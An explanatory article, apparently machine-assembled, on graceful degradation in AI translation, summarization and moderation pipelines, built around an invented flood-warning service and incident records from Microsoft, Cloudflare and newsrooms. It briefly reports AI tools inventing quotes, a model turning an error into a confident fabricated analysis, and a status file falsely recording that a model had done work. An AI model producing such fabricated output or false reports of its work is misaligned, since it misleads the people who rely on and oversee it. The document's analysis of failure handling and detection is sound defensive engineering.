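# Graceful degradation and fallback when AI translation, summarization and moderation fail

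## How the AI steps in an information pipeline fail

Graceful degradation is the engineering principle that when part of a system fails, the system should keep giving a reduced service that is still useful and truthful, instead of stopping or producing rubbish. Software that handles text now needs this principle in places where it did not ten years ago. News sites publish machine translations of their articles, phones condense a run of notifications into one line, public agencies send notices in languages that nobody on their staff can read, and social platforms use models to decide which posts to take down. Each of these is an information pipeline, a chain of steps that takes in text, changes or filters it, and delivers it to readers. An AI step is one that a machine-learning model carries out, such as translating, summarizing or moderating.

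The idea of graceful degradation goes back at least to the 1960s. Blakeney, Cudney and Eickhorn (1967), in *Design characteristics of the 9020 system*, described a computer that IBM designed for American air traffic control. If a part broke and a spare was free, the machine switched to the spare within thirty seconds without losing any functions, which the engineers called "fail-safe" mode. If no spares were left, it continued in "fail-soft" mode, running some functions more slowly and discontinuing some of the less critical ones. By 1975 engineers were calling this graceful degradation, and Borgerson and Freitas (1975), in *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems*, modeled how such machines crash. Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, applied the idea to programs, proposing a family of specifications, from strict to loose, so that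 a program running under worse conditions still has a definite standard to meet. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) argued that large distributed systems need graceful degradation as a complement to fault tolerance, because a fault-tolerant design works only up to the number of simultaneous failures its designers assumed. The language reached AI policy with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023. Under the framework, a resilient AI system can, among other things, degrade safely and gracefully when necessary.

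The air traffic computer could call up a spare because its own circuits detected the fault. Much of the difficulty with AI steps is that they can fail without any such detection, as when a translation model gets the hour of an evacuation wrong.

### One bulletin from start to finish

In an invented example, a city flood-warning service uses AI for summarizing, translating and moderating. At 7:40 p.m. the duty officer writes a bulletin of about 250 words in English. The officer warns that the river will crest near 2 a.m. and that people who live between the river and Mill Road should leave by 10 p.m. The officer adds that the shelter is the Lincoln School gymnasium, which takes pets, that nobody should drive through the Mill Road underpass, and that households uphill of Mill Road can stay where they are.

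A summarization model shortens the bulletin to a phone alert: "Flood warning. If you live between the river and Mill Road, leave by 10 p.m. Shelter: Lincoln School. Do not drive through the Mill Road underpass." The alert omits the bulletin's information about pets, which is probably a fair cut, though some pet owners might disagree. A translation model turns the alert into Spanish and Vietnamese. Ordinary software then sends each version to the phones whose owners chose that language and posts all three on the city's page. Residents reply under the post, and a moderation model decides whether to publish each reply, hide it or hold it for a person to review. One reply offers seats on an evacuation bus for a fee in advance. Another reports that water already covers the underpass.

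Translation comes after summarization, so the translation model receives the alert, not the bulletin. If the summary omits "by 10 p.m.", the Spanish and Vietnamese versions will omit it too, even if they translate the alert perfectly. Moderation can fail by publishing the bus scam or by hiding the one reply that might stop somebody from driving into the water.

If an alert service's translation model goes down, graceful degradation might mean sending Vietnamese speakers the English alert at once, with a prewritten line in Vietnamese explaining why it is in English.

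| Term | Meaning | In the flood service |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | A different mechanism that takes the place of the one that failed | The officer's own first two sentences go out when the summarization model fails |
| Failover | Doing the same job on another copy or an equivalent service | The translation request goes to a second vendor |
| Silent failure | A failure that raises no error, so the bad output passes on as if it were good | The Vietnamese alert goes out with the wrong hour |
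| Fail open | Letting content through when the step that checks or changes it has failed | Replies appear unchecked while the moderation model is down |
| Fail closed | Holding or blocking content when that step has failed | Replies wait until the moderation model is back |
| Fail stale | Continuing with the last version known to be good | The page keeps the 4 p.m. Vietnamese alert, with its time on it |
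| Placeholder | Text that fills a gap until the real content arrives | "Vietnamese translation pending" |
| Confidence threshold | The estimated chance of error above which the pipeline withholds an output or sends it to a person | A translation with more than a 5% estimated chance of error goes to the on-call translator |
| Coverage | The share of items the AI step handles itself instead of withholding | The model decides 90 replies in 100 and passes on ten, a coverage of 90% |
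| Postmortem | A published account of what went wrong in an incident and what will change | The city explains, a week later, how the wrong hour got out |

The threshold is a limit on error, so a lower number is stricter. Whether an output should fail open, fail closed or fail stale is a separate decision, and the best choice may differ between the replies and the alert.

### Kinds of failure, and which of them monitoring catches

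Ordinary monitoring software records a service's response times, processor load and share of failed requests, or sends the service a small test request at intervals to check that it answers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical monitor from Microsoft, which raises a high-severity alarm when more than 4% of calls fail over sixty minutes.

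That monitor works when a step gives no answer at all. The city's software asks for a Vietnamese translation, gets an error code or a dropped connection, and the failure counts toward the 4%. But a flood service may send only three bulletins in a month, and an hour without requests has no failure rate. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) lists low traffic among the reasons for late detection at Microsoft. Some of the failures that triggered the alarm that Chen and colleagues reproduce came from expired access keys. An expired key could go unnoticed in the city's software from one flood to the next.

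An answer can also come too late to use. Ranganathan and colleagues describe long requests that the front end of the service reported as timed out, although the machines behind it eventually finished them successfully. Monitoring catches slowness if someone has set a limit, but engineers usually base the limit on what is normal for the service, while the city needs the answer by a particular time. A twelve-minute translation is a nuisance if it starts at 7:45 p.m., but if it starts at 9:50 it reaches Vietnamese speakers after the deadline for leaving.

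The service can also return a success code without a usable translation. The response may be an empty string, text that breaks off after "Do not drive", or an apology in English that the model cannot help with this request, which the next step sends to every phone on the Vietnamese list. Content filters cause some of these failures. Chen and colleagues found filters that malfunctioned both ways, letting harmful text out and blocking valid requests, and a filter might wrongly block a bulletin about drowning. The 4% monitor counts all these failed responses as successes.

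*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wei Wu, 2026) describes two failures in a personal assistant, built on language models, that Wu runs. In the first, the user received only empty replies for 13 hours. The model had written notes into a file reserved for control signals, and after that each reply was just an acknowledgement code, which the gateway stripped from outgoing messages. In the second, the model occasionally left out one line of its answer. The program that read the answer found each field by counting lines, so everything after the missing line shifted by one place, and messages arrived with a separator where the title should have been. A few lines of code that checked the output's format could have caught either fault, but error codes could not.

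A fluent but wrong answer passes even a check of its form. A translation can turn "Leave by 10 p.m." into "leave after 10 p.m." in good Vietnamese and at the right length. A summary can drop "between the river and Mill Road", so that the whole city is ordered to leave. Wei Wu calls the worst version "fail-plausible", in which a model turns an internal error into convincing content. In one incident, a malformed character broke a request, and the error message was saved where the next model expected material drawn from about 290 saved notes. That model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models), which the user received as a routine digest, and no alarm went off. The most important fix was a single redirection that kept error messages out of the data. The flood pipeline has the same weakness. If the summarization step passes on an error message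 instead of an alert, the translation step may well translate it fluently and send it on as if it were the alert.

A gradual decline in quality is harder still to catch, because no single output has to look broken. Suppose the vendor swaps in a cheaper model, or the city renames its districts, and serious mistakes in Vietnamese alerts go from one in 200 to one in 40. Every request still succeeds. At three bulletins a month, bad alerts would go from one every five or six years to about one a year, and nobody could detect the change by counting them before someone was harmed. A decline in speed is easier to detect. Ranganathan and colleagues reported that the 75th-percentile wait for the first piece of a response rose from 0.21 to 0.27 seconds between April and June 2025, while the volume of text generated grew by about 27%. Speed is tracked by default, but somebody has to set up a way to measure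 quality, for instance by running inputs with known answers through the model.

Substitutes fail in these ways too. When a model call failed in one of Wei Wu's weekly jobs, a simple text filter took over. For weeks, it sent out leftover headings as if they were the review, while the status file recorded that the model had done the work. Another component could not find a file it needed and switched to an unfiltered mode for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the entry.

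### What the incident records show

Most of the detailed figures on how often these failures happen come from Microsoft. Chen and colleagues used the company's incident database to study its generative AI services, such as Azure OpenAI, from June 2020 to February 2024. For general statistics, they used hundreds of thousands of incidents, with an equal number from other cloud services for comparison. For symptoms and causes, they used a much smaller set of high-severity incidents with detailed accounts of the cause, which two of the researchers labeled by hand. Their agreement on symptoms was nearly perfect (a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.921). The paper omits the actual counts because of company policy.

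In the hand-labeled set, 49.8% of incidents were performance degradation, in which a service or a single interface was slow or failing. Another 35.7% were deployment failures, in which a model or its computing resources did not become available, or a customer's attempt to fine-tune a model failed. The remaining 14.5% were invalid inference, in which the service returned a bad result without any error. Low-quality responses accounted for 10.7 percentage points of that and malfunctioning filters for 3.8.

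The 14.5% figure is an unreliable estimate of the share of failures that are silent. The database includes only incidents that a person or a monitor noticed, and the hand-labeled set includes only severe ones, so bad answers that nobody reported are not counted. The total also includes deployment failures, many of which involve customers who train or tune their own models, which the city does not do. Without deployment failures, invalid inference makes up about 23% of the incidents.

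In the broad set, people, either engineers or customers, found 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, against 13.7% in other cloud services. Monitors for the AI services also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% against 3.8%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to how new the services were. Of the AI services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and many of the monitors were adapted from ones for other kinds of software. If they are right, the gap should have narrowed since. But they also note that invalid inference is often reported by users, and better versions of the same monitors would not change that.

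In the later Microsoft study, Ranganathan and colleagues examined all 156 incidents at two high severity levels on an inference platform (the machinery that runs finished models) from April to June 2025. Five engineers sorted the incidents by cause, and a repeat labeling of 31 gave a kappa of 0.89, a measure of agreement. Automatic alerts caught 115 of the 156, about 74%, before customers reported them. This rate is not comparable with the earlier 38.3%, because every incident in the later study carries an HTTP error code, and in 115 of them the code is 500, which indicates a general server fault. Such failures are easy to notice, yet automatic detection still missed about a quarter of them. Invalid output accounts for only about five of the 156 incidents.

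Failures of the inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs requests through it, caused 94 incidents (about 60%), and about 40% of those were timeouts. Infrastructure caused 31, model configuration 25 and operations six. Nearly all the incidents, 150, affected a single endpoint, the address to which a customer's requests go, so a copy elsewhere would often have been healthy. A quarter of the incidents took longer than about 32 hours to mitigate in April, and longer than about 49 hours in May.

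Neither study can supply a failure rate for other services, because both rest on one provider's internal records. Chen and colleagues caution that Microsoft's own tools remove some faults before they affect customers. The later study leaves out lower-severity incidents, and when an incident had several causes, the engineers classified it by the one that came first in the summary. A provider's records also don't show what a customer's software did after receiving an empty string. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) covers 705 failures that users reported with the open models DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, but it can't supply a rate either, because it includes only failures that people chose to report.

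Wenbin Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, used status pages, vendors' postmortems and news reports to compile a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Among the 17 companies that make their own models, Wu counts 709 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one hour and 24 hours, with an average length of about 3.6 hours. OpenAI had 175 of them, totaling 887 hours, and Anthropic had 303, totaling 838 hours. If none overlapped, that is roughly 5% of the period at each company. The totals include faults in coding tools and presumably partial slowdowns, so 5% is not the chance that a city's translation fails. Vendors that report more of their minor faults also look worse. Because 95% of the vendors' status reports give no cause, customers usually can't tell from them whether a second vendor would have failed at the same time.

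Status pages don't list mistranslations. The closest record of failures that raise no error is Wei Wu's, which covers only 22 incidents between April and June 2026, all from one person's system of about 40 scheduled jobs. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's 4,286 software tests and 827 automatic checks kept passing during most of them, and in roughly 70% of cases a person discovered the problem by reading what the system had sent out. That share is partly an artifact, because the record leaves out failures that the tests caught and those nobody has found yet. Wu and an AI assistant also classified the incidents themselves, with no outside check. Even so, the finding is a concern for the flood service, because nobody in the control room reads Vietnamese and the first person able to spot a wrong hour in the alert is a resident deciding when to leave.

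## Deciding what each output should do when its AI step fails

A team can decide how its pipeline should fail before anything breaks. It starts by listing every output the pipeline delivers and comparing how harmful it would be for each one to be missing, late, out of date, or wrong. Outputs get separate entries even if they come from the same AI step. The city's page and its phone alerts carry the same Spanish translation, but the city can correct the page in a minute and cannot take back an alert.

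### Scoring the four harms

Suppose the flood service's staff score each harm from 0 to 100, where 100 means people stay in or drive into the flood zone because of what the city sent them. The scores below are invented and apply to the night of the 7:40 p.m. bulletin. For the alerts, "out of date" means resending the 4 p.m. alert, which told residents to stay home and watch for news. For the reply filter, it means checking replies with last month's version of the model.

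| Output | Missing | Two hours late | Out of date | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English phone alert | 90 | 70 | 95 | 100 |
| Spanish phone alert | 90 | 70 | 95 | 100 |
| Reply filter | 12 | 8 | 3 | 40 |

An old alert scores worse than no alert because a resident who has just read "stay home" has a reason not to look at the river or call a neighbor, as they might if they had heard nothing. In the last row, "missing" means no replies appear all night, and "wrong" means the filter publishes the bus scam or a false claim that the underpass is clear.

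The two alert rows are identical because a Spanish speaker below Mill Road is in the same danger as an English speaker next door. Multiplying a row by its number of readers changes every score in it by the same factor, so the least harmful response stays the same even though the English list has 30,000 phones and the Spanish list has 2,000. Audience size matters for other decisions, such as which step the engineers repair first.

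Suppose one vendor hosts all three models and goes down at 7:45 p.m. The disruptions in Wenbin Wu's registry lasted about 3.6 hours on average. An outage of that length would end at about 11:20 p.m., so an alert that waits for the vendor would arrive after the 10 p.m. deadline for leaving.

The city can fail closed, fail stale or fail open. Failing open means something different for each output:

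- The English list gets the officer's first two sentences, which give the crest time and the deadline but leave out the shelter and the underpass. If that leaves one reader in ten as badly off as a wrong alert would, the harm is 10.
- The Spanish list gets the same two sentences in English, under a prewritten line in Spanish. If half the readers can understand them or quickly find someone who can, their harm is 10 and the other half's is 90, an average of 50.
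- Replies appear unchecked. With an 80% chance that a harmful one gets in, the harm is 80% of 40, or 32.

| Response | English alert | Spanish alert | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 90 | 90 | 12 |
| Stale | 95 | 95 | No saved model to run |
| Open | 10 | 50 | 32 |

The same outage now calls for three different responses. The officer's own words should go out in English at once. The Spanish list should get the English text at once too, but 50 is still a bad score, so somebody should phone the on-call translator in the same minute. The replies should wait.

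Scores like these are guesses, and a gap of five points means nothing, so it helps to change them and see whether the decision changes. No plausible change would justify holding the English alert. The decision about replies is closer. If residents' reports were the city's only source of news about the roads, the staff might score missing replies at 35, and publishing replies unchecked would become the slightly better choice.

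The outputs also affect one another. The two-sentence alert leaves out the underpass, so on this night the resident's report that water covers it is worth more than the 12 in the table. The staff could raise that value to 20 and still hold the replies, but then a person should skim the held ones. An easier fix is for the officer to mention the underpass in the first two sentences of every bulletin.

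### The case for and against each response

Failing open suits outputs whose absence does the most damage. Google's 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* gives the example of a server that cannot load its list of who may see what. If the design puts reliability first, the server gives everyone access. The service stays up but unprotected, possibly without anyone noticing. Failing open also gives anyone who wants to get past a filter a reason to crash it.

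A vendor's design choice can make a customer's system fail open. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the documentation for the filters on its Azure OpenAI service, described in October 2024 how a request went ahead unfiltered if the filter was down or too slow. The response still carried the ordinary success code, with an error message further down stating that the contents were not filtered. Software that checks only the code cannot tell a filtered answer from an unfiltered one. A city that relied on this filter would therefore send out unfiltered replies when the filter failed, unless an engineer had read that far into the documentation and handled the error.

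The other option in Google's example is to fail closed. A design that puts security first assumes that nobody may see anything until the list loads. The Coder Cafe, a newsletter on software engineering, describes a Google service that approves risky operations such as rebooting a machine. When the service cannot reach a system it needs for the decision, it rejects the request. This does little harm, since a reboot can usually wait. Failing closed does much more harm when the output has a deadline, because a fault in the check then stops the output too. If the flood service failed closed, a broken summarization model would block the evacuation alert.

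Failing stale can avoid both problems if the old version is still useful. Google's book criticizes a phone app that tries to show only the freshest content and so shows nothing when it cannot reach its servers, even though it has older content saved. The book also says the service should make any staleness clear to users and disable features that are no longer safe.

The city could sensibly refuse to reuse old alerts and still keep an old version of the reply filter ready to run, because being out of date matters more for alerts. An alert from 4 p.m. describes the river as it was then, and no label makes it a good guide for someone leaving at 10. An old filter still checks tonight's replies, only a little less well than the new one.

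Teams do not always make these choices on purpose. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (tianpan.co, 2026), a post on an engineer's blog, argues that a program's error handling usually determines the choice by accident. Code that logs an error and carries on fails open, while code that turns every unsuccessful response from the filter into a refusal fails closed. The post also claims that almost no team knows which kind it has, but this is an engineer's impression, not based on a survey. A well-documented outage does show one company's systems failing in two different, unplanned ways because of the same file.

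### The Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, passing on requests and blocking hostile ones. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a program. A file lists the inputs, called features, that the model should use. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network so that Bot Management keeps up with new kinds of bots.

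Cloudflare (2025) published a postmortem on the day of the outage. At 11:05 UTC its engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that builds the feature file then began to return duplicate rows, and the file grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than 200. The software that reads the file had a fixed limit of 200 features, partly so that it could reserve memory in advance.

Errors began at about 11:20. Cloudflare was then running two versions of its proxy, the program that relays traffic between visitors and websites. The newer one tried to load the oversized file, hit the limit and crashed because its code did not handle that case. Visitors to the sites behind it saw error pages. The older proxy kept relaying traffic, but it could not compute bot scores and gave every request a score of zero.

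The cause was hard to see at first. Only part of the database had received the change, so each new file could be good or bad depending on where the query ran. ilert's *Postmortem Library* also notes that machines swung between the two states. Sites recovered and then failed again, and Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack. Once they had traced the problem to the file, they stopped the system from producing new ones, manually queued an earlier good copy for distribution and restarted the proxy. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all systems had recovered by 17:06. A review Cloudflare published in December gives a shorter duration for the significant failures, about two hours and ten minutes.

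The older proxy's failure is a better lesson for anyone who runs a filter than the newer proxy's crash, which got most of the attention. Cloudflare's scores run from 1, almost certainly a bot, to 99, almost certainly a person. According to Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot scores*, a score of zero, which is outside that scale, means that Bot Management did not evaluate the request, not that the request is safe or human. Zero does not mean the request is a bot, either, but customers write their own rules for using the scores, and a rule that blocks everything below 30 also blocks zero. On the older proxy, customers with such rules turned away large numbers of real people, while customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

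Whether people got through depended on how each customer had written the rule. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots*, a page of sample rules last updated in April 2026, has both kinds. One pair of rules blocks a score of exactly 1 and sends scores from 2 to 29 to a further test, so a zero passes through. Another rule is meant to block scores of 1 through 29, but its formula is "less than 30", which also includes zero. That day the first pair would have failed open and the second rule would have failed closed, though customers who copied them would not have thought they were making a decision about outages.

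A default value is therefore a fallback, even though nobody chose it as one. Zero is an obvious initial value for a program to use, and it did no harm until a rule treated it as a very low score. If Cloudflare's scale had run the other way, with high scores for bots, the same zero would have let every bot through.

The city could make this mistake with its replies. Suppose the moderation model gives each reply a risk score between 0 and 1, and the software publishes anything under 0.2. If a failed call leaves the score at zero, the page fails open, whatever the staff decided in their table. The remedy is to store a missing score as a value that no rule can treat as a number, and to write a separate rule for it.

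### The last good file, and then open

Cloudflare had a second outage on December 5, 2025, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. The trigger was different, a change to a security tool, but the company saw the same weakness in both outages: code that assumed its inputs would always be valid. In the December review, Cloudflare identified two places where a sensible default would probably have protected its customers in November. The program that read the feature file could have fallen back on validated defaults, though the detector would have lost some fine-tuning. When the bot module failed, the main proxy could have let traffic pass with a tolerable classification instead of dropping it.

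By May 2026 this had become a general policy. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that systems now use the last known good configuration where they can. Where they cannot, teams have decided case by case whether the system should fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Bot Management now rejects an unreadable file and keeps the old one. If there is no old one, it fails open so that customers' traffic still arrives. Cloudflare also releases such files gradually, so a bad one should reach only a small share of traffic before the system rolls it back. The company says this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible given the mechanism, but its account mentions only a staff drill, not a test that reproduces the original fault.

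The first step of the same policy would also suit a system where letting content through is the greater harm. A moderation filter that rejects a broken update and keeps running yesterday's version loses very little, and that option has the lowest score in the city's table, 3. But it helps only if the update is what broke. When the vendor's whole service is down, the city has nothing to run a good file on, so it would need a small filter of its own. The "last known good" version is also only as reliable as the test for good. A file with 199 features, half of them duplicates, would have loaded without an error, and the network might then have saved it as the version to fall back on.

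The second step is harder to carry over. When a bot filter fails open, some unwanted programs reach websites for a few hours. Most sites can tolerate that, although the operator of a site under a password-guessing attack might prefer to take it offline. For the city's replies, failing open costs 32 and failing closed costs 12, so the city should fall back to the old filter first and then to holding replies. Similarly, according to tianpan.co, ten minutes without a filter may be acceptable for a coding assistant whose filter mostly catches passwords accidentally left in the output, but unacceptable for a chat service that children use or a health care product whose filter enforces a legal boundary.

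Cloudflare's general rule allows this, since it calls for a review of each case. But the rule compares reduced service with no service, both of which harm the people waiting for the traffic. A moderation team also has to consider the harm to anyone who sees the content, who may not be a customer.

### Who should decide

If tianpan.co is right about how these choices are made, the programmer who wrote the error handling decides today. That programmer may know how long outages last and which fallbacks can be built, but has no special knowledge of how long a family needs to leave a house. In the flood service, the emergency manager should score the alert rows, and whoever is responsible for the city's page should score the replies. The engineers should then report what each option would require, write code that matches the decision, and show each row's owner that it does. One named person per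 output is better than a committee, because somebody has to be reachable when the scores turn out to be wrong.

Google's book recommends making the hard choices before an incident. It also suggests setting a minimum level of security that the organization will not give up, then finding as much reliability as that minimum allows. For its alerts, the flood service might instead put delivery first and decide that every list always gets a message, whatever else fails. The same scores later help set the confidence threshold for a working model.

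A person must make some decisions when a step fails, because a rule covers only the situations its writers imagined. Google's book warns against letting automation make very large changes unsupervised. It suggests letting the software make changes up to a set limit, after which a human must raise the limit or decide something else. The city's software could hold replies under one post for an hour on its own, but it would need the duty officer's agreement to hold every reply on every city page until morning.

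The person who scores the harms often won't feel them, although all of this assumes they will. The people whom Cloudflare's customers turned away in November had no contract with Cloudflare and no part in writing the rules. The Spanish speakers on the city's list did not choose the vendor. Some harms also affect the decision-maker more than others. If a scam appears under the city's post, the city gets complaints and perhaps a news story, but if the filter holds back a true warning about the underpass, hardly anyone knows the warning existed. A city official who fills in the table alone will therefore lean toward failing closed, and a platform that earns money from activity will lean toward failing open, even though neither means to be careless.

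Asking the people affected would help. In an evening, the city can ask Spanish-speaking residents whether they would rather have the English text now or a Spanish one twenty minutes later, a preference its own staff could easily guess wrong. Residents will disagree, and officials will still have to decide, but they will have better information than their own guesses.

It would also help to score the worst-served group separately. The same Microsoft documentation lists eight languages in which the company specifically trained and tested its main text filters, and warns that quality may vary in others. The list includes Spanish but not Vietnamese, so a single score for "replies" would hide that Vietnamese speakers might get a worse filter even when it is working normally.

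People who had no say beforehand need some way to object afterward. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, asks that users be able to appeal wrongful removals by humans or machines, and that human moderators decide those appeals promptly. It also wants companies to regularly assess how their moderation affects human rights, publish the results, and audit outside vendors against the same principles. EFF has ordinary moderation in mind, but the case for appeals is stronger when a filter fails closed, because it then removes everyone's replies at once, regardless of what they wrote.

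An appeal can undo only some harms. The city can publish a held reply an hour later with an apology, but it can no longer help a family that got no alert it could read. When the scores are close and the people at risk had no part in setting them, the city should choose the response it can reverse.

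## Detecting failures that raise no error

A city can decide in advance what should happen when each output fails, but the plan takes effect only once a person or program detects the failure. When the flood service's software calls a translation model, a success code means only that the vendor's server accepted the request, ran the model and returned a response. The server doesn't check whether the response is a translation, let alone a correct one.

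### System text published as content

In the most visible silent failures, the public sees a status message in place of the requested output. This happened before language models existed. In 2008, Swansea Council in Wales emailed a translator the text of a road sign barring heavy vehicles, received a reply in Welsh, and put it on the sign below the English. The reply was the translator's automatic out-of-office message. According to the National Post (2008), it read "I am not in the office at the moment" and invited people to send in their work, and officials realized the mistake only when Welsh speakers pointed it out. Nobody who handled the reply could read it, and it was in the language they had asked for and came where they expected a translation.

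In January 2024 Amazon's shop listed a dresser whose title began "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request". Business Insider's *Amazon has been listing products with the title* (2024) and Tangermann, in *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names*, reported similar listings, including one for a piece of hose that was an apology about trademarked brand names. Sellers had apparently used a chatbot to write the listings and published its answers unread. Amazon removed them and said it was improving its systems. The AI Incident Database, a collection of press reports on AI failures, includes a product whose name was a chatbot's message that it had received no input, so the seller had probably sent it an empty field.

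Newspapers have also published leftover chatbot messages. On November 12, 2025, Dawn, a leading English-language newspaper in Pakistan, printed a story on car sales that contained a chatbot's offer to write "an even snappier 'front-page style' version". *Fact or Fiction*, from the American television station KGTV, confirmed the incident. The next day, Dawn's *Regret* (2025) acknowledged that someone had edited the report with AI, against the paper's policy. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such mistakes in the trade publication Press Gazette, includes four more chatbot messages that reached readers between April and July 2026, at the Telegraph, Bristol Live, Marie Claire Australia and Space Daily.

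In most of these cases, a person probably copied the text across and could have read it first. The flood service's software sends each translation straight to the phones, so any check has to be done in code.

### Checks on each output

The cheapest checks should run first, since a failure there saves the trouble of running the others.

Swansea's email had a single space that could hold either a translation or a notice about translations. A program can instead return a record with two fields, one for the text and one for a status such as "done", "refused" or "failed". The next step reads the text only if the status is "done", and treats a missing status as a failure. Ordinary code has to set the status, because a model's report of its own success is also model output. The same code should confirm that the step received something to work on. In May 2026, according to Tobitt, the Danish newspaper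 Berlingske suspended a journalist after a section of an article turned out to contain invented quotes. The AI tool was supposed to summarize expert quotes from an earlier Berlingske article, but the input did not include that article, so the tool made up its results. A test for empty input takes one line of code and hardly ever raises a false alarm. But the status field misses any fault that the surrounding code can't detect, including nearly all wrong translations.

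Vendors usually also return a short code for why the model stopped writing, such as reaching a natural end, hitting the caller's length limit, or running into a filter. The city's software should accept only the natural end, so that it blocks an alert cut off after "Do not drive". Limits count tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes, and Vietnamese has generally needed more of them than English, so a limit tested only in English may be too tight. A false alarm leads to one repeated request. The check can miss a polite refusal written as a complete sentence, or a translation that skips the alert's last sentence, because both often reach a natural end.

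Software can detect refusals by searching for telltale phrases. A list drawn from some of the Amazon titles would have caught most of the others. It would have missed Dawn's closing offer, the Telegraph's stray paragraph proposing two additional subheads, and the Space Daily article that opened with a chatbot saying it had all the sources it needed, because these messages have almost no wording in common. The search also flags legitimate text. If a news site translated Tobitt's list, which quotes the Telegraph and Space Daily messages, the software could hold the translation. The city can use a stricter list, because an evacuation bulletin never contains an apology or an offer to rewrite the text, but it needs a separate list for each language. To detect cut-off text, the software can ask the model to finish with a fixed marker, then remove it. If the marker is missing, either the text is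 incomplete or the model omitted the marker, and a second request will usually show which.

The next check is language identification, in which a small program estimates what language a text is in. It stops an English apology from reaching the Vietnamese list, as well as an alert that came back untranslated. Running it on each sentence also finds a single line left in English. It would not have helped Swansea, whose out-of-office message was in correct Welsh. False alarms come mostly from short texts full of names. "Shelter: Lincoln School" looks like English even in a translated alert, so the software should remove known place names before this check.

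Comparing lengths catches outputs that are far too short or too long, such as an empty string or an alert with a chatbot's commentary attached. The software divides the number of characters in the translation by the number in the source and compares the result with the usual range for that language. This check can miss smaller omissions. The English alert has 147 characters. Suppose Spanish versions normally run a fifth longer, at about 176. A Spanish alert that breaks off after "Do not drive" has lost about a fifth of its text but is still roughly 93% as long as the English. Any limit strict enough to reject it would also reject good translations that are concise.

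The most important check for the alert is matching names and numbers. The software extracts "10 p.m.", "Mill Road" and "Lincoln School" from the officer's bulletin and looks for each in the output. It should not extract them from the summary, which may already have lost the deadline. Summaries need a different rule because they are meant to leave things out. Every number in the summary must appear in the bulletin, and a few required items, such as the deadline and the area, must appear in the summary.

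The same idea works for quotations, which can be matched exactly against the source. In May 2026 the New York Times corrected an article that had presented an AI tool's summary of a Canadian politician's views as a direct quotation. A search of his speeches for the quoted words would have found no match.

Matching can miss errors in how the correct items relate to each other. If an alert tells people to leave by 10 p.m. because the river will crest at 2 a.m., a translation that says "Leave after 10 p.m." or swaps the two times would still contain the correct hour. Catching these errors takes something that compares meaning, such as a second model or a bilingual person. Matching also raises more false alarms than the other checks, because good translations often write names and times differently. A Spanish translator may write "las 10 de la noche" or "22:00" for the hour and "Escuela Lincoln"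 for the school. The city can prevent most of these false alarms by listing the accepted forms of its own streets, shelters and times. A town can do this in an afternoon, but it is much harder for a news site that covers the whole world.

The last check on a single output looks for repetition and copying. Models sometimes write the same phrase over and over, and the software around them sometimes returns a saved answer to an earlier question. The check counts repeated phrases, measures how much of the text is identical to the source, and compares the text with recent outputs. Two different bulletins should never produce the same alert. This comparison could also have caught the Amazon apologies without anyone knowing their wording, since unrelated products had nearly the same name. It misses an old answer with small changes, and it flags legitimate repeats, such as the monthly siren test,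 unless it also checks whether the inputs were the same.

False alarms add up across the series. If seven checks each wrongly flag 2% of good alerts, independently of one another, together they flag about 13%. Bad alerts are also rare, so even accurate checks can flag mostly good ones. Suppose one translation in 200 has a serious error, and the checks together catch 90% of those and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. In 1,000 translations they will flag about 54, of which 50 are fine. In the city's table, sending English in place of a good Spanish alert scores 50 points of harm, half as much as sending a wrong alert. If the software withheld every flagged translation, the 50 false alarms would add about 2,500 points of harm, while catching four or five errors would prevent only about 225. A flag should therefore trigger a quick step that can clear the alert, such as another request or a call to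 the translator, and only an obvious failure, like an empty string, should block the text outright.

False alarms at a news site mostly create extra work for editors. At 400 translated articles a day, the same 5% false-alarm rate sends about 20 good articles to an editor. If nearly all the flagged articles turn out to be fine, the editor will start approving them without reading them.

### Well-formed output from damaged input

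Many pipelines check only that an output has the right format, because the next program will crash if it doesn't. An experiment published in August 2026 suggests that passing this check can mean little. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) used 60 cases based on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, with four versions of the evidence in each. One was clean, one was condensed so that it lost details, one lacked required pieces, and one contained conflicting material. For each version, the language model GLM-5.2 made a decision, audited the evidence and the decision, and then tried to recover from any problem, a stage called escalation. Of the 720 calls, 713 left usable records.

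Rahman counted an output as well formed if a program could read all its required fields, and as successful if the model had also marked it as valid.

| Evidence | Well formed: decision | Well formed: audit | Well formed: escalation | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% | Same as well formed |
| Condensed | 85% | 80% | 72% | 0% at every stage |
| Pieces missing | 58% | 68% | 53% | 0% at every stage |
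| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% | 0% at every stage |

When Rahman compared each damaged case with its clean version, the share of well-formed outputs rose in all nine comparisons, by 7 to 37 percentage points, while success fell by 41 to 52 points. The three increases for missing pieces are small enough to be chance. Anyone who tracked only formatting errors would have concluded that the pipeline was improving. The audit stage detected the damage in all 141 of its well-formed outputs on damaged cases, but the escalation stage repaired none of the 112 that it could have.

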